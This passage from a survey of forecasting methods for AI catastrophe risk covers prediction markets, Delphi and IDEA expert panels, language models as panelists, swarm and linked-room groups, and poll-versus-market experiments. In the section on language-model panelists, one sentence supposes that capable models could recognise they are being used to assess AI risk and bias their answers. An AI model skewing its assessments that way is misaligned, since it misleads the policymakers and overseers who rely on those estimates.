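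### The case for markets

In a prediction market, unlike on Metaculus, someone who knows a topic well can bet ten times as much as everyone else. Traders who are often wrong lose money and have less to bet next time, so Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, suggest that a price weighted by traders' wealth may be more accurate than a simple average. On Polymarket, 3.14% of accounts were responsible for most of the new information in prices, according to work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues cited in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026).

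Prices can also change much faster than the results of a monthly survey such as LEAP. A trader who reads an announcement first can profit by buying until the price reflects it. Across 208 geopolitical events, Fan and colleagues found a median gap of two minutes between the first public report of an event and the time when a contract's price reached 95 cents and stayed high.

The most interesting argument is that traders can learn from the price itself. *From Prediction Markets to Interpretable Collective Intelligence* (Osipov and Osipov, 2022) gives an example with three equally likely outcomes, x, y and z. Half the traders know whether y happened and the other half know whether z happened. The actual outcome is x, so each trader can rule out one alternative and gives x a probability of 50%. Any ordinary average of their answers is also 50%, even though their combined knowledge is enough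 to show that x happened.

If the first price in a market equals the traders' average belief, a contract that pays a dollar if x happened starts at 50 cents. If y had happened, half the traders would have known it and given x no chance, so the price would have been 25 cents. The same is true of z. Everyone can therefore infer from the 50-cent price that neither y nor z happened, and the price rises to a dollar. Extremizing the average belief would have no effect, because it is exactly 50%.

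Real traders seldom know this much about what the others know. Osipov and Osipov also discuss evidence that markets may fail to combine information when traders can communicate only through the price.

Surveys can also give people a financial reason to be accurate. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, notes that survey researchers could pay respondents using a proper scoring rule, and could question a random sample of the population instead of just those who like to bet. A later section covers the experiments that compare the accuracy of markets and polls.

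### When the price is the average belief

The five forecasters from the previous section put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40%. If they trade with one another, the price depends on how much money each of them has and how much risk each will accept.

Wolfers and Zitzewitz show that the price equals the average belief if traders have "log utility" and wealth is unrelated to belief. Log utility means that every doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, which makes them moderately cautious. A trader with wealth $w$ who believes the probability is $q$ and faces a price $p$ then buys

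$$\frac{w(q-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

shares. With \$1,000, a belief of 70% and a price of 60 cents, that is 417 shares for \$250. Demand rises in proportion to the gap between belief and price, so purchases and sales balance at the mean. If some traders are richer, the price is a wealth-weighted mean.

Manski instead considers risk-neutral traders, who care only about expected profit. Each spends their whole budget on Yes if they think the price is too low, and on No if they think it is too high. In a large market where budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price then equals the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies. At a price of 75 cents, 75% of traders think the event is more than 75% likely.

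| Who is trading | Price of the catastrophe contract |
|---|---|
| Log utility, equal wealth | 10.2 cents |
| Log utility, the person at 40% has four times as much money | 21.4 cents |
| Log utility, the person at 0.01% has four times as much money | 6.4 cents |
| Risk-neutral, equal budgets | 20 cents |
| Risk-neutral, the person at 40% has four times as much money | 40 cents |

These prices differ more than sixfold, although nobody's belief has changed. A reader who sees only the price can't tell which row applies. Manski proves that in his model a price $p$ is compatible with any mean belief between $p^2$ and $2p - p^2$. At 75 cents, this range runs from 56% to 94%. Manski concludes that prices near 0 or 1 are more informative, because the interval is narrower there. That helps less with rare disasters, because the interval is still wide in relative terms. At a price of 1 cent, the mean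 belief could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1.99%, a 199-fold range.

Manski's traders are unusually reckless, and more cautious traders produce smaller gaps between the price and the mean belief. Wolfers and Zitzewitz tried several attitudes to risk and found that prices between 20 and 80 cents were generally very close to the mean belief. They also tested a contract on George W. Bush's re-election in 2004, which cost 55 cents on the eve of the vote. Polls suggested that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Every set of assumptions they tried implied a mean belief close to the price. The gaps were largest when prices were near $0 or $1 and when traders disagreed strongly. Both conditions hold for the five forecasters, and probably for most questions about AI catastrophe.

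*More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, a 2004 post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, calls Manski's paper "something of a red herring". It argues that supporters of markets claim that the price is a good predictor and never claimed that it is the average opinion. This is a fair reply about elections, because anyone can compare hundreds of prices with results. It is weaker for questions about extinction, where nobody can make that comparison. A price on such a question is useful mainly as a summary of what informed people believe, and Manski questions that interpretation.

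Wolfers and Zitzewitz assume that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets, but AI progress can also affect the value of their other investments. An investor with a fortune in AI shares might buy contracts that pay if AI progress stalls, even at a price that seems too high, because the payout would offset losses on the shares. Enough such purchases would make a slowdown look more likely than the buyers believe it is.

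### Bias at low prices

A contract on an impossible event can still trade at several cents. Suppose the contract settles in a year and traders can earn 4% in a bank. A No share will certainly pay a dollar, but that dollar is worth only 96.2 cents today. Nobody who wants the bank's return will pay more, so the Yes price can stay at 3.8 cents. Fees can also keep prices too high. If the fee is one cent per share, a trader who thinks an event has a 1% chance would expect to lose money by betting against it at a Yes price of 1.5 cents.

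Gamblers have long known of a similar pattern, the favourite–longshot bias, in which bets on unlikely outcomes earn less on average than bets on likely ones. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, looked for it in 588 million Polymarket trades by calculating what each purchase would have earned if the buyer had kept the shares until the question resolved. For each dollar spent, shares bought below 10 cents lost 19.3 cents, and shares bought at 90 cents or more gained 0.83 cents.

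If that loss applied evenly, events priced at 5 cents would happen about 4% of the time. But the 95% confidence interval for the loss includes zero, and the result depends on how the contracts are weighted. Low-priced shares lost 6.3 cents per dollar when every contract had equal weight, but gained 4.1 cents when each group of related contracts had equal weight. Applying a standard correction to a low price on an AI contract would therefore be rash.

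### Contracts that pay in 2100

At 4% interest, a guaranteed dollar in 2100 is worth $1/1.04^{74}$, or about 5.5 cents, in 2026. Suppose a contract pays out based on whether AI causes some catastrophe short of extinction by then. A trader who thinks the chance is 10% should value a Yes share at 0.55 cents and a No share at 4.9 cents. Because the two prices add up to a dollar, No costs 4.9 cents or less only when Yes costs at least 95.1 cents. If Yes is priced between 0.55 and 95.1 cents, this trader has no reason to buy either share and hold it until 2100.

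Suppose the price is 10 cents and a trader is certain that the catastrophe won't happen. They can buy No for 90 cents and collect a dollar after 74 years, a return of about 0.14% a year. In the bank, the 90 cents would grow to \$16.40 in that time. So the trader doesn't correct the price, even though they think it is too high.

People can sell their shares long before 2100. A trader might buy at 10 cents, hoping to sell at 20 after the next alarming AI incident. Such trading can keep the market active, but the price then partly reflects guesses about what later traders will pay. Play money doesn't remove the problem either, because a trader can use the same balance on questions that settle sooner. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that traders may prefer those questions to ones whose payoff is still months away.

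Market prices are even less informative about extinction, because nobody can collect on a Yes share if everyone is dead. Apart from any chance to resell it, the share is worthless whether the probability of extinction is 1% or 99%. A No share pays whenever anyone is alive to collect. Traders would therefore push the Yes price towards zero even if there were no interest rate, so a low price would not be evidence of safety.

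Disasters that leave survivors create a milder version of this problem. After a collapse, a dollar might buy very little or be desperately needed, and traders would have to allow for that when deciding what to pay.

### Possible repairs

The simplest fix is to pay interest on deposits. If the platform invests the dollar behind each pair of shares at 4%, the winning share pays \$18.22 in 2100, and traders lose nothing compared with keeping their money in a bank at the same rate. But the interest has to match what traders could earn elsewhere. If the platform pays 3% when they could earn 4%, the deposit will be worth about half as much in 2100 as the same money invested elsewhere. Traders also have to believe that the platform will exist and be solvent in 74 years. Interest doesn't fix markets on extinction, because traders who correctly bet on it still can't collect.

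Another option is to trade on something that resolves soon, such as whether an AI system will reach a dangerous level on a particular evaluation next year. Suppose the market price implies a 30% chance. To get the risk of catastrophe from this, someone still has to estimate the probability of catastrophe both if the system reaches that level and if it doesn't. If those probabilities are 5% and 1%, the total risk is $0.3 \times 5\% + 0.7 \times 1\% = 2.2\%$. Raising the 5% to 20% makes the total 6.7%. The result depends mostly on these two probabilities, which the market doesn't provide.

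Conditional contracts seem closer to what a government needs. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions because a 20% probability alone does not show a decision-maker whether any action would change it. A market on harm from AI could cancel all bets and return the stakes unless, say, a pause in AI training takes place. The price would then be a forecast of harm given a pause. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, reports that when people bet on event A given event B, only logarithmic market scoring rules leave the probability of B unchanged.

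If a pause has only a 2% chance, a trader who researches a contract conditional on a pause has a 98% chance of earning nothing for the effort. The prices can also mislead, because governments may be more likely to pause when AI looks dangerous. Harm could then be more probable given a pause than without one, even if pausing reduces it. A conditional contract on extinction also has the same payout problem as a plain one, since it too depends on eventually settling whether extinction occurs.

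Osipov and Osipov propose a play-money market that can settle without anyone knowing the answer. When trading ends, a random draw decides who wins. If the final price is 30 cents, every Yes share has a 30% chance of paying out. Someone who thinks the price is too low can buy Yes shares and then publish their reasons, since persuading others will raise the final price and their own chance of winning. The scheme assumes that no individual can distort the final price. It could work for questions about extinction, because it pays out without waiting to see whether extinction happens. But a group that shares a mistake would suffer no penalty for it, and a large enough faction could make its own bets pay out. The proposal is theoretical, and it no longer ties payouts to the truth, which was a large part of the case for markets.

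### AI contracts and insiders

Polymarket and the US exchange Kalshi take real money, while Manifold uses play money. Most AI contracts that attract real money are about near-term events, such as product launches and leadership changes at AI companies.

In Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe's data, traders paid \$260 million for shares in Polymarket's technology contracts, which include more than AI, between November 2022 and March 2026. That was 1.1% of the total, compared with 37% for sports. The average for the 4,308 technology contracts was about \$60,000 each.

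Platforms and researchers count trading volume in different ways. Fan and colleagues put Polymarket's total volume up to September 2026 at about \$110 billion, counting every share at its face value of one dollar. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe count what buyers paid, and get \$24.6 billion up to March. A trade of 1,000 shares at 2 cents is \$1,000 by the first method and \$20 by the second, so the first method can make long-shot contracts look far busier than they are. Some trades are also fake. In the geopolitical markets they studied, Fan and colleagues attributed 13.8% of traded shares to accounts that appeared to be trading back and forth for no purpose.

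Many contracts about AI pay out if something happens by a certain date, so their prices reflect both whether traders expect it to happen and when. One week before the US strike on Iran in February 2026, a contract on a strike by the end of that month cost 20 cents, while one on a strike by the end of the year cost 75 cents. Dividing the first price by the second gives a probability of about 27% that a strike would happen by the end of February, if there was to be one that year. Across 282 sets of such contracts, Fan and colleagues found that only about an eighth of the information in prices was about when an event would happen. These contracts were all about geopolitics, but the finding is still a reason to be cautious about Sarma and colleagues' observation that prediction markets put artificial general intelligence in the 2030s.

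Someone also has to decide whether the event happened. On Polymarket, a participant proposes an outcome to a system called UMA, and anyone can dispute it. If someone does, holders of UMA's digital token vote. This is probably good enough for deciding whether a product has launched, but it seems less suited to deciding whether a system counts as "generally intelligent". A token holder might also have bet on the outcome.

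People inside AI companies often know in advance how a market about their company will resolve. In February 2026, Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that OpenAI had dismissed an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets. OpenAI did not name the employee or the trades. The analytics firm Unusual Whales separately identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on events connected with OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts had bet more than \$309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its browser. Another new account made over \$16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return as chief executive after his removal in November 2023. The timing suggests insider trading, but it doesn't prove who was behind the accounts or what they knew.

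Contracts with deadlines seem especially exposed to insider trading. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* puts 87.5% of documented insider cases, across all subjects, in this category. An employee may know a release date weeks before the public does, and a senior employee may be able to change it. In April 2026 US prosecutors brought what *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (2026) describes as the first federal indictment for insider trading on a prediction market. They accused an Army master sergeant of making about \$410,000 by using classified information about an operation in Venezuela.

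Insiders partly help someone who only wants an accurate forecast, because they push the price towards the truth. But Semafor's *The digital casinos need pit bosses* argues that other people don't want to bet in a market they think is rigged, and that large trading firms will stay away if they expect to lose to insiders. Secrecy also limits companies' internal markets. Atanasov and colleagues quote Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, who said that the questions the company most wanted forecasts on were so sensitive that it feared breaking securities rules. An AI company considering an internal market on its own safety tests might well have the same worry.

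People can also trade to change the headline. In the LMSR market with $b = 100$, if the true probability is 50% and a company's supporter pushes the price to 60 cents, the supporter's expected loss is about \$2. With $b = 10{,}000$ it would be about \$204, still less than most advertisements cost. Other traders can profit by pushing the price back, but only if they notice, have money available and trust their own estimate more than the price. The rewards for a successful push have probably grown because Dow Jones announced in January 2026 that it would display Polymarket odds in its publications, including *The Wall Street Journal*.

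## Delphi panels and live group forecasting

Traders in a prediction market can watch the price at any time, but they can't tell from it why other people are buying or selling. Delphi panels and most live groups exchange reasons as well as estimates. The main difference between the two is that members of a Delphi panel answer alone and learn what the others think between rounds, whereas members of a live group learn this while they are still answering.

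People who answer alone can't copy one another's mistakes, which lowers the covariance between their errors. But if they have misread the question or missed an important fact, they also find out later.

| Method | When participants learn what others think | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Classical Delphi | Between rounds | Anonymous answers and reasons |
| IDEA protocol | After a first estimate made alone | Answers and reasons, in a group discussion |
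| Real-time Delphi | As soon as they have answered | The group's current answer and reasons |
| Swarm interface | While answering | The movement of a shared marker |
| Conversational system | While answering | Arguments from their own room and, through AI agents, from other rooms |

### What happens between rounds

Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Experts read briefing material and separately write down their estimates and reasons. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the panel agrees, where it disagrees and what the outliers argued. The experts then revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the answers converge. Because the summary is anonymous, a junior researcher can contradict a famous one, and anyone can change their mind without embarrassment.

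Expert panels are slow and expensive. Three Delphi rounds typically take three to four months, and specialists may charge several hundred dollars an hour. For the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1990 risk assessment of five nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of parameters over several years.

Convergence alone doesn't show that a panel has learned anything. Suppose the five forecasters who put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 40% see only their mean, 10.2%, and all move halfway towards it out of deference. The mean stays at 10.2%, but the median rises from 1% to 5.6%. If they see only the median instead and move halfway towards that, the median stays at 1% and the mean falls to 5.6%. Nobody has learned anything about AI in either case, yet one aggregate has changed a lot. It therefore helps if a Delphi study publishes its first-round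 answers and says which statistics the panelists saw.

Written reasons can also reveal misunderstandings of the question. If the forecaster at 40% explains that they were counting a stock-market crash as a catastrophe, the facilitator can clarify the question. If that forecaster then drops to 2%, the mean falls to 2.6%, this time because the facilitator corrected a misunderstanding.

### The IDEA protocol

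IDEA stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". It is a modified Delphi process that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, adopted for AI risk. It has four steps:

1. Each expert studies the evidence and makes an estimate alone.
2. The experts discuss their estimates as a group.
3. Each expert can revise their estimate in light of the discussion.
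4. An analyst combines the revised estimates.

In live group forecasting, the experts talk to one another directly, which classical Delphi avoids. A conversation can clear up a misreading in minutes, but it also gives confident speakers more influence. The experts don't have to agree, since the analyst collects a separate estimate from each person at the end.

Experts following the protocol also give each estimate in four parts: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and highest. Having experts choose a range and then rate their confidence in it is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people told to give a 90% interval often give one that is too narrow.

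Because experts choose different confidence levels, their ranges aren't directly comparable. A common solution is to stretch or shrink each range to a standard level. If $L$, $B$ and $U$ are the lowest value, best guess and highest value, $C$ is the stated confidence and $S$ is the standard level, the adjusted limits are

$$L' = B - (B-L)\frac{S}{C}, \qquad U' = B + (U-B)\frac{S}{C}$$

Suppose an expert's best guess for the success rate of an attack is 30%, with a range of 20% to 60% and a confidence of 50%. Rescaled to a standard confidence level of 80%, the range becomes 14% to 78%. This method crudely assumes that the range widens in proportion to confidence, and it can produce impossible probabilities, below 0% or above 100%. Murray and colleagues instead fit each expert's answers about a probability with a beta distribution, a flexible curve that only covers values between 0 and 1.

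### Estimating cyberattack risk at different benchmark levels

Murray and colleagues, who work at the research organisation SaferAI, wanted to convert benchmark scores into estimates of harm. Their method divides the risk from a type of cyberattack into four factors:

$$\text{annual damage} = \text{attackers} \times \text{attempts per attacker} \times \text{chance of success} \times \text{damage per success}$$

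Suppose ten groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs \$2 million. The expected damage is \$20 million a year. If an AI system raises all four factors by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to \$101 million. Moderate errors in estimating the factors also multiply if the estimates are all too high or all too low.

The first step is to estimate what each factor would be without AI, mainly from incident reports and other historical data. A specialist then reviews the numbers. To check whether reviewers were paying attention, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the explanations for those three. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it is easier to spot a false number than to produce a correct one, and the test involved only one person.

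The experts then estimate how AI would change each factor. They see a benchmark task and imagine an AI system that succeeds more than nine times out of ten on this task and on easier ones, but usually fails on harder ones. For example, they might estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to this system would be to develop a particular kind of malware. The experts repeat the estimate for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. An analyst can then draw a line through the answers and read off an estimate for any system whose benchmark results are known.

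Real systems may not fit this description well, because they sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easier one. The experts also have to judge what else a system could do if it could solve the task they are considering, and two experts might judge this very differently.

Experts receive historical data, advice on forecasting and simple calibration exercises before they begin. Superforecasters question the experts' reasoning during the discussion. A single risk model can still take the experts up to a month of part-time work. To reduce this work, the cyber models leave out the effect of AI on any step that already has a success rate above 85%.

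A computer simulation combines the answers by repeatedly picking an expert at random and drawing values for all the factors from that person's estimates. This keeps each expert's assumptions together and preserves disagreement, much like LEAP's published pooled distributions. But the simulation doesn't allow for some links between factors. For instance, more criminals would probably attempt an attack if it became more likely to succeed. Murray and colleagues also warn that their intervals describe uncertainty about average values, so the method probably understates the risk when a few attacks cause most of the damage.

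There is some evidence on how much a panel's estimates depend on who takes part. In an earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), two human panels used the IDEA protocol to estimate how likely an attacker was to develop malware successfully with AI systems of five capability levels. Both panels started from a 25% chance of success without AI. Lorenz and Fritz calculate that the panels' average estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the five levels. Either panel's results alone would have given little indication of this difference.

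### The Delphi study of 272 experts

IDEA panels are small because each member has so much to estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked a much larger group less detailed questions. The 272 experts, from 37 countries, rated 24 types of AI risk, ranging from discrimination and fraud to weapons and systems that pursue their own goals. Participants needed at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. Of the 826 people invited through channels the team could track, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Others joined through professional networks or volunteered on a public form.

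The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw charts of the group's answers and anonymous comments, with summaries written by a language model. In later rounds, the form already contained each person's previous answers, which saved time but also made it easiest to leave them unchanged. In total, 214 people (79%) completed all three rounds.

Experts rated the severity of a risk over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic". They rated only subjects they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

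The catastrophic level covered much more than extinction, including many outcomes that nearly everyone could survive. An outcome qualified if it caused more than a million deaths or more than \$100 billion in financial losses. It could also qualify in any of eight other areas of harm, for example through power cuts across several countries, a global loss of privacy or "authoritarian lock-in".

Under "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risk, the experts' mean probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest was 21.5% for "dangerous capabilities" (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%), followed by 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. False information, also among the five risks with the highest average severity, received 12.8%.

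The threshold for a catastrophe is much higher for deaths than for financial losses. US government agencies commonly value preventing one death at over \$10 million, so a million deaths would equal more than \$10 trillion, at least a hundred times the financial threshold. Saeri and colleagues accept that the thresholds may not match and that some experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify. The scale also has a gap, because a \$50 billion loss is too large for "severe" and too small for "catastrophic".

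We therefore can't infer much about the probability of extinction from a 21.5% chance of reaching this level. Saeri and colleagues contrast their results with forecasting tournaments in which estimates of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. One tournament set its threshold at 800 million deaths, so even a perfectly consistent forecaster would give a much higher probability to Saeri and colleagues' version. They also argue that their estimates agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but for an estimate of 10%, that range runs from 1% to 100%.

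Adding up the probabilities of the 18 risks would also be wrong. If each risk had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% if the risks were independent, but only 10% if a single disaster would count under all 18 headings. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for this combined probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated.

The use of means matters here too, because the experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are. With 34 raters, a mean of 10% could come from four people who say 85% and thirty who say zero. The study applies its formal criteria for consensus only to ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it.

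The experts also considered a scenario in which governments and companies take "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps. Their estimated probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks and at or above 5% for all 24. The steps were deliberately vague, so one expert may have imagined strict licensing and another a few voluntary audits. A government therefore probably can't use these numbers to estimate how much any particular policy would help.

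Specialists who volunteer to answer questions about AI risk, and then rate only their own subjects, may be unusually worried. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge this and add that their experts had no proven forecasting record. The ranking of risks may not be safer to use than the probabilities, because the top five had average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on a five-point scale, which is too close to say much about their order.

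### Language models as Delphi panelists

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether language models could do this work faster. They gave five copies of the same model different personas, such as a malware specialist, a threat analyst and a compliance officer. Each copy wrote an estimate and an explanation. Another copy summarised the answers without attributing them, and the original five then revised their answers. Most of the comparisons used GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, two leading models from 2025.

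In some tests, Lorenz and Fritz could check the panel's answers because they had hidden an AI system's score on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the remaining results. The two models' average errors on three benchmarks were between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Guessing the average of the remaining scores gave errors of 12.3 to 20 points.

These results are good, but they are limited evidence about Delphi panels of language models. The panelists answered only once in these tests, so they never saw any feedback. Their estimates also depended heavily on recognising the systems. When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlation between estimated and actual scores was weak on one benchmark and negative on the other two. On the CyberGym benchmark, the largest error was for a hidden system that had outperformed every system the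 panel could see. Forecasts of AI risk usually have the same problem, because they concern systems more capable than any yet tested.

The other tests compared language models with human panels. On the malware questions, GPT-5.1 differed from one of the two human panels by an average of 5 percentage points, and Opus 4.1 by 12.8. Both gaps are smaller than the 16.6 points between the two human panels, but this is partly because the humans agreed so little, and a model's agreement with one panel doesn't show that either panel is right.

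Lorenz and Fritz also used language models to repeat a human study of ransomware by Barrett and colleagues, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). Participants estimated ten quantities, each at several levels of AI capability. The models' probability estimates were close to the human medians. Their estimates of open-ended numbers, such as the number of attackers, were further away, and Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases from the most capable AI systems.

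According to the question sheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who do pay an average of \$550,000. The experts had to estimate the amount paid by those who pay. Four of the five panelists on each model mistakenly began by multiplying the two numbers, giving \$165,000, the average over all victims. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median at every capability level. The written explanations made the misreading easy to find, and the exercise was easy to repeat, whereas a human facilitator would have had to call everyone back.

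Personas with different job titles added less variety than different models did. In the first round on the ransomware questions, answers differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model, and by 4.8 between models with the same persona. After feedback, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the gap between models was still 4.4. Five personas on one model are therefore a bit like one forecaster answering five times. Lorenz and Fritz suggest using the spread of first-round answers and the disagreement between models as signs of uncertainty, because the final spread is too narrow.

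The models also did worse on less familiar questions. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a study in which specialists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under strong warming, the models' median was about 65 millimetres and the specialists' median was 120. Nobody knows yet which is closer.

Jackson and colleagues object that using language models to estimate the danger from language models is circular, because the estimator is built in much the same way as the system it assesses. Better accuracy wouldn't entirely remove this objection. More capable models might also detect when they are being used to assess AI risk and give biased answers, and policymakers may trust the results less even if they are as accurate as those of human experts. For now, language models seem most useful for finding badly worded questions and estimating minor parameters,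 while people estimate the ones that matter most.

### Real-time Delphi

Real-time Delphi, which the futurist Theodore Gordon helped develop in the 2000s, also saves time by abolishing the rounds. A participant enters an answer on a web page, which then shows the group's current average or median and other people's reasons. If the answer is far from the rest, the page may display a request for an explanation. Participants can return and revise their answers as often as they like until a deadline, and their latest answers form the final result.

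Participants in live group forecasting don't all have to be online at once. This is convenient for busy experts, but the first person to answer sees no one else's arguments, while the last sees everyone's. If most of the early participants never come back, the result will mix answers people gave alone with answers they gave after reading those of others. The Metaculus community prediction is a similar mixture.

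### The swarm interface

In a "swarm", everyone has to take part at the same time. The best-known version comes from Unanimous AI, a company founded by the engineer Louis Rosenberg, who took inspiration from how honeybees collectively choose a nest site. Possible answers appear around the edge of a screen, with a marker in the middle. Each participant uses a mouse or finger to move a small magnet, which pulls the marker towards the answer they prefer. The software combines all the pulls many times a second and moves the marker accordingly. Participants can change direction at any moment, and the group has an answer when the marker settles on one, usually after about a minute.

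Suppose twelve people are choosing between 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% as the probability of some AI accident. Seven pull towards 20% and five towards 1%, so the marker drifts slowly towards 20%. Two of the five see that they are losing and switch to 5%, which they still prefer to 20%. Some of the seven, who were never very sure, join them, and the marker turns towards 5%. A poll would have recorded only the twelve first choices, whereas the swarm's answer also depends on who is willing to give way. Unanimous AI's software also records how steadily people pull as a sign of their confidence.

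A stubborn person has more influence on the marker than a thoughtful one who changes their mind, even if the stubborn person knows less or is wrong. Participants also can't share their reasons. Someone who knows that a benchmark is flawed can pull harder but can't tell the others about the flaw. If a regulator later asked why the group chose 5%, the group would have little to show except a recording of moving magnets.

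### Conversations in linked rooms

Unanimous AI's more recent systems let people talk. A large group can't hold a useful conversation in a single room. If 100 people share an hour equally, each can speak for 36 seconds, whereas in rooms of five each has 12 minutes. But people in separate rooms can't learn from one another, and an expert can correct only the four others in the same room.

The conversational system tries to solve this with AI agents, and works roughly as follows:

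1. The software divides the participants into rooms of about five and gives everyone the same question.
2. An AI agent in each room follows the discussion and picks out the main arguments.
3. It passes an argument to an agent in another room, which presents it there as if it were another participant.
4. The people in that room can accept, reject or improve the argument, and their agent can pass the result on.
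5. The software tracks how strongly people support each answer and combines this into a single result for the whole group.

An argument that starts in one of 20 rooms will reach all of them within ten minutes if the people in each room it has reached share it with a new room every two minutes.

Live group forecasting is meant to draw on the knowledge and variety of a large crowd while letting its members reason with one another as they would in a small team. A good argument from one person could reach everyone, while a domineering speaker could directly take over only one room. It would also take about an hour, whereas Saeri and colleagues needed three months.

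An agent that leaves out a technical qualification changes the argument for everyone who hears it later. If all the agents run on the same language model, they may tend to select the same kinds of argument, which would bring back the shared errors that separate rooms are supposed to prevent. Jackson and colleagues' worry about circularity also applies in a weaker form when the subject is AI risk, since a language model would be choosing which arguments about its own dangers people hear.

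No published study appears to have used a swarm or a linked conversational system to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. Most published tests have concerned sports results, financial prices and simple estimation tasks, which are easier to score. The closest thing in AI risk work is probably the discussion step of the IDEA protocol, but its participants give separate estimates before and after they talk. A live session also requires enough domain experts to meet at a set time, which is difficult to arrange. Murray and colleagues spread their two rounds of estimates over a longer period partly for this reason.

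## Experiments comparing polls, markets and live groups

Many comparisons of polls and markets are hard to interpret because people who choose to trade may differ from people who answer surveys. If traders follow the news more closely, a market could be more accurate than a poll even if trading itself didn't improve the forecasts. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assigned people to a method and gave every group the same questions.

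IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, ran a geopolitical forecasting tournament from 2011 to 2015. One of the competing teams, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers and ran markets and polls side by side. A typical question was whether China would seize a disputed shoal before a certain date. The tournament scores below use the older 0-to-2 version of the Brier score, on which a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.5.

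### Random assignment to markets or polls

*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017), by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues, covers two seasons of the tournament, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. Traders used an order book and competed on earnings. Poll participants stated probabilities, alone or in teams, and competed on their Brier scores. Teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*. The researchers kept superforecasters out of the comparison by moving them to a separate group after each season.

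In both seasons, market prices were more accurate than the simple mean of the poll answers. Team polls were more accurate than the market only when the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls had their biggest lead early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

An organisation that replaces its market with a survey and averages the answers could therefore get worse forecasts. Teamwork may also explain part of the polls' lead, because team members could discuss the questions, while traders learned one another's views mainly from prices. The result therefore doesn't show that stating a probability is better than trading.

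### Stated beliefs and prices from the same people

Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, removed that difference by collecting both kinds of forecast from the same people. They studied 535 participants in one of the tournament's markets, who had to state how likely they thought an event was, from 0 to 100, before they could place an order. The study covered 113 yes-or-no questions, which stayed open for an average of 102 days.

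The researchers then combined the stated beliefs in steps, which shows where the improvement came from.

| Forecast | Brier score (0 to 2) | Improvement over previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Market price | 0.227 | |
| Simple mean of stated beliefs | 0.283 | |
| Only the most recent 20% of beliefs | 0.249 | 0.034 |
| Also weighted by past accuracy | 0.217 | 0.032 |
| Also extremized | 0.210 | 0.007 |
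| Mean of the price and the final belief aggregate | 0.210 | |

Dropping old answers and favouring accurate forecasters produced about nine-tenths of the gain, and extremizing produced the rest. The split might have been different if the researchers had added the steps in another order. They chose the settings using data from an earlier season, so the settings weren't fitted to these 113 questions.

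The formula gave each person a score from 0.1 to 1 for past accuracy and weighted their answer by that score raised to the fourth power, so the best forecaster's answer could count 10,000 times as much as the worst forecaster's. This comes close to picking a small group of good forecasters and ignoring the rest.

The final belief aggregate was only slightly better than the market price, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p = 0.15$). Dana and colleagues equate the difference to giving the correct answer a probability of 67.6% instead of 66.3%. The mean of the aggregate and the price was significantly better than the price alone ($p = 0.004$) and beat it on 85% of the questions, so the stated beliefs must have contained information that the price lacked. There is less evidence that the price added anything to the beliefs, since including it did not change their average score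 of 0.210.

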